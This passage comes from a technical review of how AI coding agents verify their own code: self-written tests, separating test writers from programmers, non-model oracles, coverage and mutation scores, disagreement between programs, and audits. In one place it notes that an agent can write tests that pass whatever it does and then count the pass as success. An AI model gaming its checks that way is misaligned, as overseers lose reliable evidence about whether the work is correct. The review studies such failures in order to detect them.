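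| Model | Instruction | Tasks with the intended change | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | no new tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | no new tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in solved tasks was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved the same number of tasks with tests as without, but it solved 27 tasks only with tests and another 27 only without them. These changes in both directions suggest that many outcomes vary from run to run regardless of the instructions.

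The results don't prove that the tests were worthless. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so a substantial loss remains possible. Both models that stopped writing tests solved fewer tasks, with a combined drop of 22 across 1,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

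Each model also attempted each task only once under each instruction, and some of the earlier runs used a different version of the agent program. The paper's first version, from February 2026, described the experiment as measuring the causal effect of tests and suggested that they offered only marginal benefit. The revised version drops the causal claim and says the results do not establish that agents work equally well without new tests.

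The benefit of writing fewer tests is much clearer than the harm. Kimi K2 Thinking used about half as many input tokens when it wrote fewer tests, and a developer could use the freed computation for a second attempt or a different kind of check. The study did not test this.

### What an agent's own tests are still good for

Even a test with no expected output can reveal that a program crashes, including when the model misread the task in the same way while writing the code and the test. In the records that Chen and colleagues examined, 8% to 31% of the commands that ran an agent's test files ended with an error, depending on the model and on whether it solved the task. Some of these errors came from mistakes in the tests or missing software, so the figure is not a count of faults found, but the agent could see from each error that something had gone wrong.

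The mistakes that remained in agents' BOBA-Bench submissions are consistent with this. GPT-5.6-sol labeled the failures and put only 4% in a mixed category that includes syntax errors, edits to the wrong file and gaps in knowledge. Agents that run their code before submitting it would probably catch most syntax errors, although strong models make few of them anyway.

Printed values can help an agent find the cause of a known bug. Between 70% and 78% of them showed a function's result, an intermediate value or part of an object. If someone reports that a total is wrong, the agent doesn't have to judge that itself and can print the numbers that go into the total to look for where the calculation fails.

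*REAgent* (2026), which describes a system for resolving reported software problems, finds that tests can also improve repairs when many of them are wrong. It counts a set of tests as correct if the tests reproduce the original bug and pass after the official repair, and if the set's checks on existing behaviour pass both before and after the repair. On average, 23% to 46% of the system's tests met this standard, compared with 13% when a model wrote tests without extra guidance. The share rose when the system had more rounds to revise the tests. These percentages don't show how many repairs the tests improved.

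*ExecCritic* did measure repairs, and the benefit depended on which model wrote the tests. GPT-5.6-sol's tests helped, while Qwen3.5-35B's own tests did harm. An agent working alone can easily write a test that passes whatever the agent does, then count the pass as success. The system excludes such tests by requiring that the unrepaired code fail them, but this rule can't exclude a test that fails for the wrong reason.

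## Which kinds of separation make a check more independent

An agent that relies on its own tests could get a more independent check by writing the tests in a fresh conversation, having a different model write them, giving the test writer information the programmer lacked, or letting something other than a language model decide what is correct. Each option removes some causes of shared errors but leaves others.

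Ghanem lists six things that a program's author and its checker may share. The last column of the table gives the separation that could remove each one.

| What both share | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both models learned from the same public code | A non-model oracle; rarely a different model |
| Model lineage | Both models started from the same base model | A model from an unrelated family |
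| Training procedure and vendor | One company trained both models | Another company's model |
| Tools and context | Both work in the same conversation | A fresh conversation, in part |
| Verification method | A language model judges the result | A non-model oracle |
| Basis of judgement | Both rely on one reading of the request | Outside information |

According to Ghanem, switching vendors addresses only the training procedure and part of the lineage. Ghanem's list of factors comes from an argument rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show how much each factor contributes to shared errors.

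### A fresh conversation

Writing the tests in a fresh conversation hides the program and the reasoning behind it, so the model can't copy expected outputs from faulty code. *On the risk of coding before testing* found that this separation alone improved fault detection. But the same model still interprets the same request, so the code and the tests can share a misreading.

Those habits seem to matter more than the conversation when models review finished work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 documents written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Only ten were code, and the rest were tutorials and scripts for talks. The reviewers listed the errors they found but didn't write any tests, so the results apply only indirectly to testing.

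Song scored each review with F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that matched a planted one. Claude scored 28.6% in a fresh conversation and 27.1% in the conversation that had produced the document, but the difference was not statistically significant. A second review in the original conversation scored 21.7%, significantly lower than the review in a fresh conversation.

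Both kinds of review also found much the same errors. Song measured overlap by dividing the number of errors that both reviews found by the number that at least one found. The overlap was 60% between a review in a fresh conversation and one in the original, and 52% between two fresh reviews. The comparison is imperfect because a reviewer in the original conversation could also see the request, and Song could not check the records of Claude's reviews against the model's raw output.

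### A different model

Switching to another model changed which errors the reviewers found. Two reviews by the same model overlapped by 52% to 62%, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. The other reviewers were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

Different models still missed many of the same errors. In one pair of reviews, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their findings had been independent, we would expect an overlap of about 24 errors (56 × 64/150), but the overlap was 35. Together they found 85 errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64.

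That gain of 21 errors may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Song therefore also compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4, leaving out one document because a review had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference too small to rule out chance. Using a different model doesn't help if it is a much worse reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest reviewer, scored 24.0% when it had both the document and the request, below Claude's score in a fresh conversation.

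*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* examines the same question for tests. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a test suite for a Python module, and a tool then planted small faults in the module to see which ones the suite missed. A critic model received a list of the missed faults and wrote more tests to catch them, for up to four rounds. The critic was either Claude Sonnet 5 again or GPT-5.6-terra, a similarly priced OpenAI model.

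The researcher preregistered the first experiment, fixing the hypotheses and the statistical test in advance. It found no significant advantage for the critic from another company. That critic caught five faults that the same-model critic missed, and missed none that the same-model critic caught (p = 0.0625). Both critics caught nearly every fault in three of the four modules, which left little room for a difference.

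An earlier analysis of this experiment reported a very large advantage for the OpenAI critic, with a p-value below 10⁻⁶⁴. But Claude wrote longer replies than the OpenAI model, and the system cut some of them off at a 16,000-token limit and discarded their tests. Correcting this removed nearly all of the apparent advantage.

Another weakness of the first experiment was that each critic started from a different initial suite. In the second, both critics started from the same suite, and the researcher repeated this with five suites per module. The table shows the average share of missed faults that the same-model critic caught, and how much more the other company's critic caught.

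| Module | Same-model critic | Advantage of the other critic, in points |
|---|---|---|
| graph-guard | 50% | 44.0 |
| packaging | 77% | 19.5 |
| rag-guard | 87% | 6.7 |
| idna | 99% | 1.1 |
| Average | 78% | 17.8 |

The 95% confidence interval for the average advantage runs from 3.9 to 34.7 points, but one run on the packaging module strongly affects it. Claude caught no faults in that run because its first reply had a formatting error and its second exceeded a new limit of 32,000 tokens, while the other critic caught 39 of 40. Without this run, the average advantage falls to 12.9 points, and under a stricter analysis the interval starts just above zero.

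The graph-guard results are better evidence that the models differ. Claude caught 5 of the 10 remaining faults in each of the five runs, including three in which the system accepted all its replies. The other critic caught all 10 in four runs and 7 in the fifth. The remaining faults involved small numerical tolerances, and another model found inputs for them that Claude repeatedly missed.

Even so, planted faults can't show whether a model overlooks its own mistakes. The system also kept a new test only if the original code passed it, so no test it kept could expose a misreading in that code. The experiment measures how well the critics chose inputs when they knew what to look for. By that measure, the same model closed most of the gaps in its earlier tests once it had a list of them.

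Whether two models come from different companies is also a poor guide to how different they are. Ghanem cites a comparison of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found that the models made broadly the same coding errors. Ghanem proposes measuring how correlated the errors are for each pair of code-writing and test-writing models, separately for each kind of fault, and measuring again whenever either model changes.

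### Information that the programmer did not have

Two unrelated models can misread the same sentence. Tests written with information about the intended meaning can catch the misreading, even if the same model wrote the program. That information can be as little as one input from a release note, as in *Accepted but Wrong*, or a message that verification failed, with no further detail, which helped Cuadron and Gupta's agents find some of their mistakes.

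The clearest evidence about complete rules comes from Haeri and Ghelichi. Their test writer caught more faults when given the complete rules than when given only the request. The rules also prevented false alarms. The next table shows how often each kind of test rejected correct code.

| Correct code | Tests from the request, with instructions to try edge cases | Tests from the full rules |
|---|---|---|
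| Three small functions with unusual rules | 33% | 0% |
| Functions from Python's standard library | 68% | 0% |
| Version tools from Python's packaging library | 100% | 0% |

On the packaging code, the tests written without the rules would have rejected every correct program. A stricter test suite usually catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. With the rules, the tests caught more faults and raised fewer false alarms, because the test writer no longer had to guess.

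The researchers had chosen the tasks and written the rules, which could have biased the results, so they added six tasks whose rules came from published standards, such as the ISBN standard. Tests written from the full rules caught every fault in these tasks, compared with 32% for tests written from the request. The advantage disappeared on HumanEval+, where the requests are already fairly complete, as we would expect if the rules help by supplying missing information.

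The researchers also damaged the rules on purpose. When they removed the rules about invalid input, the tests caught only 6 of the 30 faulty programs instead of all 30, but every remaining test was correct. When they added a wrong rule that treated the fault as correct behavior, the tests still caught all 30 programs because the correct rule was also on the list, but 15 of 87 tests had the wrong expected result. If the wrong rule had replaced the correct one, the faulty programs would presumably have passed.

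Asking the model to write the rules from the request recovered only part of the benefit. The model mostly restated the behaviour the request already described and left out the error conditions the request didn't mention. Longer instructions based on the same reading of the request therefore add little independent information.

People's earlier attempts at a problem can also provide outside information. Ma and colleagues developed SAGA, a method that builds tests from human solutions to programming contest problems. A language model analyzes ten correct solutions to identify the boundary and special cases they handle. It also compares wrong submissions with the same person's later corrected versions to find inputs that produce different outputs. The model then writes scripts that generate test inputs, and a solution known to be correct supplies the expected outputs.

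The researchers tested SAGA on 270 recent problems with an average of 41 wrong submissions each. Each method in the table used DeepSeek-V3 to write 50 tests per problem. The last column gives the share of problems where the method's tests caught every wrong submission.

| Source of the tests | Wrong submissions caught | Problems with every wrong submission caught |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes inputs and expected outputs (TestChain) | 68.3% | 12% |
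| Random inputs, outputs from a correct solution | 81.1% | 17% |
| SAGA, correct solutions only | 88.0% | 26% |
| SAGA, wrong and corrected pairs only | 88.2% | 27% |
| SAGA, both | 90.6% | 33% |

The random inputs and SAGA's inputs both had trustworthy expected outputs, so better inputs explain the gain from 81.1% to 90.6%. The version of SAGA that saw only correct solutions did nearly as well as the version that also studied wrong submissions to a problem, which could have had an unfair advantage in catching similar ones.

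Ma and colleagues also found that models made similar mistakes to one another, while people's mistakes varied more. Human solutions may therefore suggest inputs that a model would overlook. But SAGA needs a correct solution and earlier attempts at the same problem. Contest websites have these, but a developer starting a new program does not, so SAGA is more useful for building benchmarks and training data than for checking new programs.

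### Oracles that are not language models

Some methods don't rely on a language model for the right answer. They share no training data with the model that wrote the code, but each can detect only certain faults.

| Oracle | What it compares the program with | Faults it can judge | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older version of the program | Its behaviour before the change | Unintended changes | Old faults and mistakes in new behaviour |
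| General properties | Rules that should hold for many inputs | Broken rules, on the inputs tried | Wrong outputs that obey the rules |
| Crash-finding fuzzer | The requirement that a program not crash | Crashes and some memory errors | Wrong answers from a program that runs normally |
| Proof | A formal specification | Any violation of it, on any permitted input | Mistakes in the specification |

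An older version of the code can provide expected outputs with little effort. The developer runs both versions on the same inputs and compares the results. This could help catch many of the mistakes in BOBA-Bench, where agents often broke behaviour that had worked before. But someone has to decide which differences the request called for, and a model that misreads the request can get that wrong too. An older version also can't provide expected outputs for a function that didn't exist before.

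A property check generates many inputs and tests whether the code obeys a rule on each one. The rule might be that decoding an encoded message returns the original. Nobody has to work out the expected output for each input, so one rule can cover thousands of cases. The computer applies the rule reliably, but a rule written by a model can contain that model's misreading of the task.

In the "same characters" task, one reasonable property is that swapping the two words never changes the answer. The faulty program that counts letters has this property, so the check passes on every input. A better property is that repeating a letter already in a word never changes the answer. Checking this would expose the fault, but a model that wrongly treats letter counts as relevant would not write that check.

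A fuzzer runs a program on large numbers of unusual or random inputs and checks for crashes. Developers often combine it with a sanitiser, a tool that stops the program when it misuses memory. These tools look only for faults that almost no user would want, so they don't depend on anyone's interpretation of the request, but they also can't check most of what the user requested. The letter-counting program doesn't crash on any pair of words, so it would pass however long the fuzzer ran.

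Ghanem describes the weakness of such tools as limited coverage, not a lack of independence. They make few of the mistakes a language model makes, but they don't check business rules or who should have access to what.

### A proof can contain the same misreading

*Intent Formalization* (2026) distinguishes tests, which check a finite number of inputs, from proofs, which cover every possible input. A proof needs a formal specification, a statement of the required behaviour precise enough for a machine to check. Few programs have one, so a language model may have to write it from the request.

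Suppose a model misreads "the same characters" as a question about anagrams. It writes a formal specification that requires "true" exactly when every letter occurs equally often in both words. A prover can then establish that the letter-counting program meets this specification for every pair of words. For "aab" and "abb", the proof guarantees the output "false", which is wrong because both words contain the same letters, "a" and "b".

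A specification can also be too weak. *claimcheck* (2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification is missing the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI coding agents wrote in Ada/SPARK, a language with tools for proving properties of programs. Part of its code for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, stored two bits in each of a series of numbers, which was correct for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The prover accepted the code, which also passed the tests for the smallest version.

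Tests with known correct answers for the larger versions finally exposed the fault. They covered only a few inputs, but their expected outputs didn't depend on the agent's reading of the standard. The tests for the smallest version were equally trustworthy but found nothing, because the agent's reading and the correct one gave the same result there.

Even specifications that researchers treat as correct contain misreadings. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited the reference specifications in a benchmark for verified programs in Lean, a language for writing proofs. Among 34 problems whose specifications had errors of meaning, the most common error was a misinterpretation of the description, which affected 21 problems.

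*claimcheck* proposes a way to catch these errors. One model translates the formal specification into ordinary English without seeing the request, so it can't read the intended meaning into the specification. A second model then compares the translation with the request. Hiding the request from the first model is the same idea as hiding the code from a test writer. The method should help when the specification fails to express what its author meant. But if the second model also reads "the same characters" as a question about anagrams, it will find the specification correct.

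### A stronger test writer or a different one?

A competing view is that independence matters less than skill, so a developer should have the best available model write the tests. Chen and colleagues' comparison of test writers on software repairs suggests this, as do Song's reviews, in which the gap between the strongest and weakest outside reviewers was larger than the gap between reviewing in a fresh conversation and in the original one.

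Further support comes from Ma and colleagues, who ran the same method, SAGA, with different models. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, SAGA caught 79.8% of wrong submissions, slightly fewer than random inputs from the much larger DeepSeek-V3. With the 32B version of the same model, it caught 90.5%. A copy of the 7B model trained on tests that SAGA had produced caught 89.4%. The model's skill at writing tests therefore made about as much difference as the human solutions did.

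Even a more skilled test writer can't recover a rule that nobody has stated. Haeri and Ghelichi repeated their comparison with six test writers from two companies. For each one, adding the full rules left detection the same or better, and false alarms the same or lower. In another experiment, they varied the model that wrote the program. After repairs, programs by each of the small, medium and large Claude models were correct 62% of the time when the tests were based only on the request, and 100% of the time when the tests were based on the rules.

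Information about the intended behaviour isn't enough by itself. In one study, a rule required a chunk size of at least 1. The test writer tried 0, which the faulty program already rejected, and missed the fault at −1. The tests in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* detected at most about 30% of the faults, even with a description of the intended behaviour and inputs known to trigger the faults.

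The evidence therefore favours having a stronger model write the tests over having one that is merely different. When the request is incomplete, it favours outside information over either. A different model of similar strength is still useful as a second check, because two models find partly different faults.

Cost is seldom a reason to avoid these separations. A fresh conversation costs little more than having the model read the request again. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, switching the critic from Claude to another company's model reduced the critic's cost over 20 runs from $11.14 to $2.01. The two models had similar prices, but Claude wrote nearly seven times as much text and had more failed rounds. With a different pair of models, switching could easily increase the cost.

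Generating tests from the full rules costs about the same as generating them from the request, roughly $6 to $7 per thousand tasks. The larger expense is the time of someone who knows the rules. Haeri and Ghelichi's tasks needed only about five rules each, and a model could draft most of them, but the rules it left out were usually the ones that caught the faults.

The person who supplies those rules can also lose their independence. Ghanem points out that people who see a machine's verdict first tend to adopt its assumptions, and recommends that they record their own judgement beforehand. For tests, this would mean writing down the expected output for a doubtful case, such as "aab" and "abb", before seeing what the model's program returns.

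## Judging generated tests without a correct program

Without a reference solution, a developer who has just had a model write a program and its tests can't calculate the tests' miss rate or false-alarm rate. The developer can still measure other things:

| Signal | What it measures | If program and tests share a misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How much of the program the tests run | Can still be perfect |
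| Mutation score | How many small planted faults the tests catch | Can still be perfect |
| Disagreement among programs | How often programs for one request give different outputs | Drops to zero if every program has the misreading |
| A second model's surprise | How unlikely another model finds an answer | Weak if the second model makes the same mistake |
| Audit | How many passing programs an outside judge finds faulty | Exposes it, unless the judge shares it |

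### Perfect scores for the wrong reading

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes that occur at its decision points, such as the "true" and "false" results of an if-statement. Neither measure depends on the tests' expected outputs, but the mutation score does, because a planted fault counts as caught only if a test fails.

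Here is a three-line Python program for the "same characters" task, written by someone who thinks that letter counts matter:

```
def same_characters(a, b):
    a, b = sorted(a), sorted(b)
    return a == b
```

The program puts the letters of each word in alphabetical order and checks whether the results are identical. Suppose the same writer adds two tests, one expecting "true" for "cab" and "bca" and the other expecting "false" for "aab" and "abb". The program passes both tests, which together run every line of it. The next table shows what happens when we change the program.

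| Change to the program | "cab", "bca", expect "true" | "aab", "abb", expect "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Return the opposite answer | fail | fail |
| Always return "true" | pass | fail |
| Always return "false" | fail | pass |
| Leave the first word unsorted | fail | pass |
| Compare sets of letters | pass | fail |

The tests catch all five changes, for a mutation score of 100%. But the fifth change produces the correct program. The misguided test rejects it, and this counts as a success in the score. Mutation tools usually make simpler changes, like the first four, but a model asked to plant faults could easily make the fifth.

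A mutation score measures how well the tests detect changes to the current program, whether or not that program is correct. *Who Verifies the Builder?* treats whether a program meets its specification and whether the tests would detect a fault as separate questions, and uses mutation analysis only for the second.

Failing tests can also raise coverage, including those that fail because their expected outputs are wrong. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined 14,320 tests that four models wrote for complex Java functions. About 20% did not run successfully, and wrong expected outputs caused 16% of those failures.

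Shi and colleagues propose a more detailed check that lists the cases a function's tests should cover. The models' tests tried empty inputs in 39% of the places where such inputs applied, negative numbers in 24%, and "true" and "false" values in over 93%. A developer can see from the list which tests to add, but not from a single percentage. However, the list comes from the code, so it can omit a requirement that the programmer overlooked.

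### Do the scores predict which faults tests will catch?

Coverage and mutation scores could still be useful if suites with higher scores usually caught more real faults. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) tested this in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* with the same 318 Java methods and 13 model configurations as in their study of misguided tests. They were replicating two studies from before language models, which had found that the relationship largely disappeared among suites of the same size.

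The models first wrote tests from the repaired methods. A suite counted as detecting a fault if it contained at least one effective test. Within a single model's suites, the correlation between coverage and detection was typically below 0.2, and mutation scores were also weak predictors of detection. A developer using one model therefore learns little from either measure about which of that model's suites will catch a fault.

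The scores were more useful for comparing models. The next table shows how each model's average score correlated with the share of faults its tests detected.

| Score | Full suites | Ten tests per suite |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Branch coverage | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Mutation score, all planted faults | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Mutation score, only planted faults the tests reached | 0.49 | 0.53 |

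Models whose tests covered more branches also tended to have tests that caught more faults, even with the number of tests held constant. The correlation was 0.86, but with only 13 model configurations, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.59 to 0.96. That interval treats the configurations as independent, although some are versions of the same model.

These results apply to regression testing, where the current code is correct and the tests should catch later mistakes. When the models wrote tests from the faulty methods instead, coverage was only weakly related to detection, both within and between models. Zhao and colleagues did not calculate mutation scores for these tests, because mutation analysis uses only tests that pass on the current program, which excludes every test that found the fault.

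A developer checking a newly written program has no correct version to compare it with. High branch coverage may help them choose a model for writing regression tests, but it is weak evidence that the program is correct.

### Hard faults in model-written code

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* examines the same question for faults in model-written programs. Five models wrote 233,300 Python programs, of which 73,785 differed from the reference solution on at least one test. Most of these faults were easy to trigger. The researchers kept only programs on which fewer than a quarter of the available tests triggered the fault, then chose the hardest one for each combination of task and model, which left 6,066 faults.

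For each fault, one study repeatedly drew small suites from a pool of generated tests, adding tests until the suite matched the whole pool's statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score. These suites triggered 33%, 39% and 32% of the faults on average, respectively, but detected only 1% to 2%. The whole pool detected only 3% to 8%, depending on the task set. The main problem was therefore the tests themselves rather than how they were selected, because they often triggered the fault but expected the wrong output.

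The researchers then had a model rewrite the expected outputs of the triggering tests from the task description, without seeing the faulty program. For suites selected by mutation score, this raised detection by about 6.6 percentage points on average. Detection rose most, from 1% to 28.6%, for faults in GPT-5-mini's programs on BigCodeBench.

For suites selected by coverage, the reported detection rates hardly changed. The paper's explanation is that the new method changes only the expected outputs, not the inputs. But better expected outputs should help any suite whose inputs trigger a fault, however it was selected. The new outputs may never have been used in the coverage-selected suites, so the average gain is best treated as a result for the mutation-selected suites only.

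This study and the one on Java methods both find that coverage is a weak indicator of whether tests will expose a fault already in the code. The 1% to 2% detection rate is specific to faults chosen for their difficulty, so it does not show how often tests miss faults in ordinary programs.

### Disagreement puts a floor under the error rate

If an input has only one correct output and two programs written for the same request give different outputs for it, at least one program must be wrong. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to estimate, without a reference solution, how often a model is wrong.

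Suppose we draw two programs, A and B, independently from the same model, and a random input x. The incoherence I is the probability that their outputs differ, and the error E is the probability that one program's output is wrong:

I = P(A(x) ≠ B(x))

E = P(A(x) ≠ correct output for x)

The outputs can differ only if A is wrong, B is wrong, or both are. Each is wrong with probability E, so the probability that at least one is wrong is at most 2E. Therefore

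I ≤ 2E, or E ≥ I/2

If two programs disagree on 10% of inputs, the model's average error is at least 5%. The disagreement rate doesn't set an upper limit on the error, because programs can produce the same wrong output.

The "same characters" task illustrates this for a shared misreading. Suppose the two readings give different answers on 10% of inputs, and every program correctly implements one of them.

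| Programs with the misreading | Incoherence | Minimum error from the formula | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 1% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Incoherence is the same when 10% of programs have the misreading as when 90% do. When every program has it, incoherence is zero, even though error is at its highest.

The same argument can reveal a weak test suite. If two programs that pass the suite disagree, the suite has accepted at least one faulty program. Suppose that seven letter-counting programs and three set-comparing programs all pass. If we draw two of the ten at random, with replacement, they will follow different readings 42% of the time, so at least 21% of the passing programs must be faulty. The actual figure is 70%, because the seven letter-counting programs are the faulty ones. The disagreement also supplies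 an input, such as the pair "aab" and "abb", for which someone can look up or decide the right output.

### How many errors disagreement finds

Valentin and colleagues tested incoherence with 16 models from 2025 and earlier, on 426 tasks from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers compared the programs' outputs on 1,000 inputs. The programs disagreed on 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks where at least one tested output was wrong.

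Unanimous programs were more reliable, but not always correct. On MBPP, the average error was 30% overall and 19% on tasks with no disagreement. On HumanEval, it was 11% overall and 5% on tasks with no disagreement.

Adding programs improved error detection more than adding inputs. With GPT-4o on MBPP, disagreement between programs revealed 40% of the tasks with errors when the model wrote two programs, 72% with ten and 81% with fifty. Going from 100 to 10,000 inputs raised detection only from 68% to 74%. Fifty programs for every task cost about $44, compared with $9 for ten.

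Making the model's choices more random also raised detection on MBPP, from 54% at the lowest setting to 81% at the highest. A more varied set of programs is more likely to include one that avoids the common mistake.

The paper reports no false positives, which follows from its assumption that each task has a single correct function. But if a request leaves a detail open, such as which standard-deviation formula to use, two acceptable programs can return different results.

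Ranking the 16 models by incoherence, or how often each model's programs disagreed with one another, gave almost the same order as ranking them with reference solutions, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. This can help someone choose a model, but the programs from a model that does well on average may still all agree on a wrong answer to a particular request.

### Asking a second model

A second model may detect an error that the first model makes every time. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measures how unlikely the first model's answer is according to the second model. The score is exp(−S), where S is the average log-probability per token that the second model assigns to the answer, given the question. A higher score means a less likely answer. The earlier study of misguided tests used the same measure. The check takes little compute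 because the second model doesn't have to generate any text.

The experiments used multiple-choice questions, trivia and school mathematics rather than code, with models of at most 8 billion parameters. The researchers report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, the second model's surprise averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. On mathematics, the figures were 0.62 and 0.58.

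The signal failed when the models had similar gaps in their knowledge. For one pair on the trivia questions, it scored 0.42, worse than chance, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85. A stronger second model helped on trivia, but models of similar size from different families did just as well on the multiple-choice questions.

In the study of misguided tests, all three scoring models, when given the faulty code, predicted the text of misguided tests better on average than that of effective ones. A second model that reads the faulty program along with its tests might therefore favour the wrong tests.

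We can also run both models' programs and compare the outputs, which avoids mistaking an unusual coding style for an error. But *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation (2025)* warns that programs from different models can contain the same errors. In its example, a generated condition for checking outputs also accepts both a wrong program and a correct one, because the condition does not fully check cases with no answer.

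Another approach trains predictors on the model's internal activity to detect whether code is correct. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift? (2026)* reports AUROC values of 0.70 to 0.88 when the predictors were trained and tested on similar material. The values fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 when the predictors had to distinguish correct from faulty programs for the same problem in an unfamiliar programming language. Training these predictors also requires programs already known to be correct or faulty.

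### Auditing the programs that passed

An audit measures directly how often faulty programs get through. We draw a random sample of programs that passed their tests and have someone who knows the intended behaviour judge each one. If u is the true share of faulty programs among the passes, the probability of finding no faults in n audits is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest fault rate that is still compatible with a clean audit at 95% confidence:

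u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 60, u is 4.9%. Valentin and colleagues use the same formula to limit how often programs disagree, but an audit uses a trusted judge, so it limits how often they are wrong. If the audit does find faults, the limit is higher:

| Passing programs audited | No faults found | One fault found | Three faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% | 34.4% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 12.4% |
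| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |

If the tests are unreliable, an audit of 60 programs that passed them will probably find at least one faulty program. If 9% of passing programs were faulty, the audit would find one more than 99% of the time. Even if only 2% were faulty, it would find one 70% of the time.

Users of the programs most need to know the fault rate among passes, but this differs from the miss rate. If 99% of a model's programs were correct before testing, auditing 60 passing programs would find no faults 55% of the time, even if the tests accepted every program. To estimate the miss rate, we also need to audit a sample of the programs that failed.

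Suppose that 690 of 1,000 programs pass their generated tests and 310 fail, and that audits suggest 60 of the passing programs and 240 of the failing ones are faulty. By these estimates, the tests missed 60 of the 300 faulty programs, a miss rate of 0.2, and 70 of the 700 correct programs failed, a false-alarm rate of 0.1.

### What an audit needs, and where it fails

The judge has to know more about the intended behaviour than the request states. A reviewer who takes "the same characters" to mean anagrams will approve the letter-counting program, and even 60 such approvals don't show that the program is correct. The best judge is the person who made the request or an existing system whose behaviour the program must reproduce.

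Even a judge who understands the request may overlook faults. If the judge catches half of them, an audit of 60 programs that finds no faults puts an upper bound of about 10% on the fault rate, instead of 5%. A model can be a much worse judge. Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer in Cuadron and Gupta's study, rejected only 23% of wrong programs. At that rate, the same audit result would give a bound of about 21%, and the bound would be higher if the reviewer tended to miss the same faults as the tests.

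The sample also has to represent the programs that people will use. Sixty programs for three requests provide much less information than one program for each of 60 requests, because programs for the same request often share a mistake. An audit of small utility functions doesn't apply to billing software. A new audit is also needed when the model, prompt or test-writing method changes.

Auditors must also count every fault they find. If they repair a faulty program and then record it as correct, or keep drawing new samples until one is clean, the 95% confidence no longer holds. Even a low fault rate may be too high. If 5% of accepted programs are faulty, a company that accepts 10,000 would have 500 faulty ones, and the audit does not show which they are or how much harm they could do.
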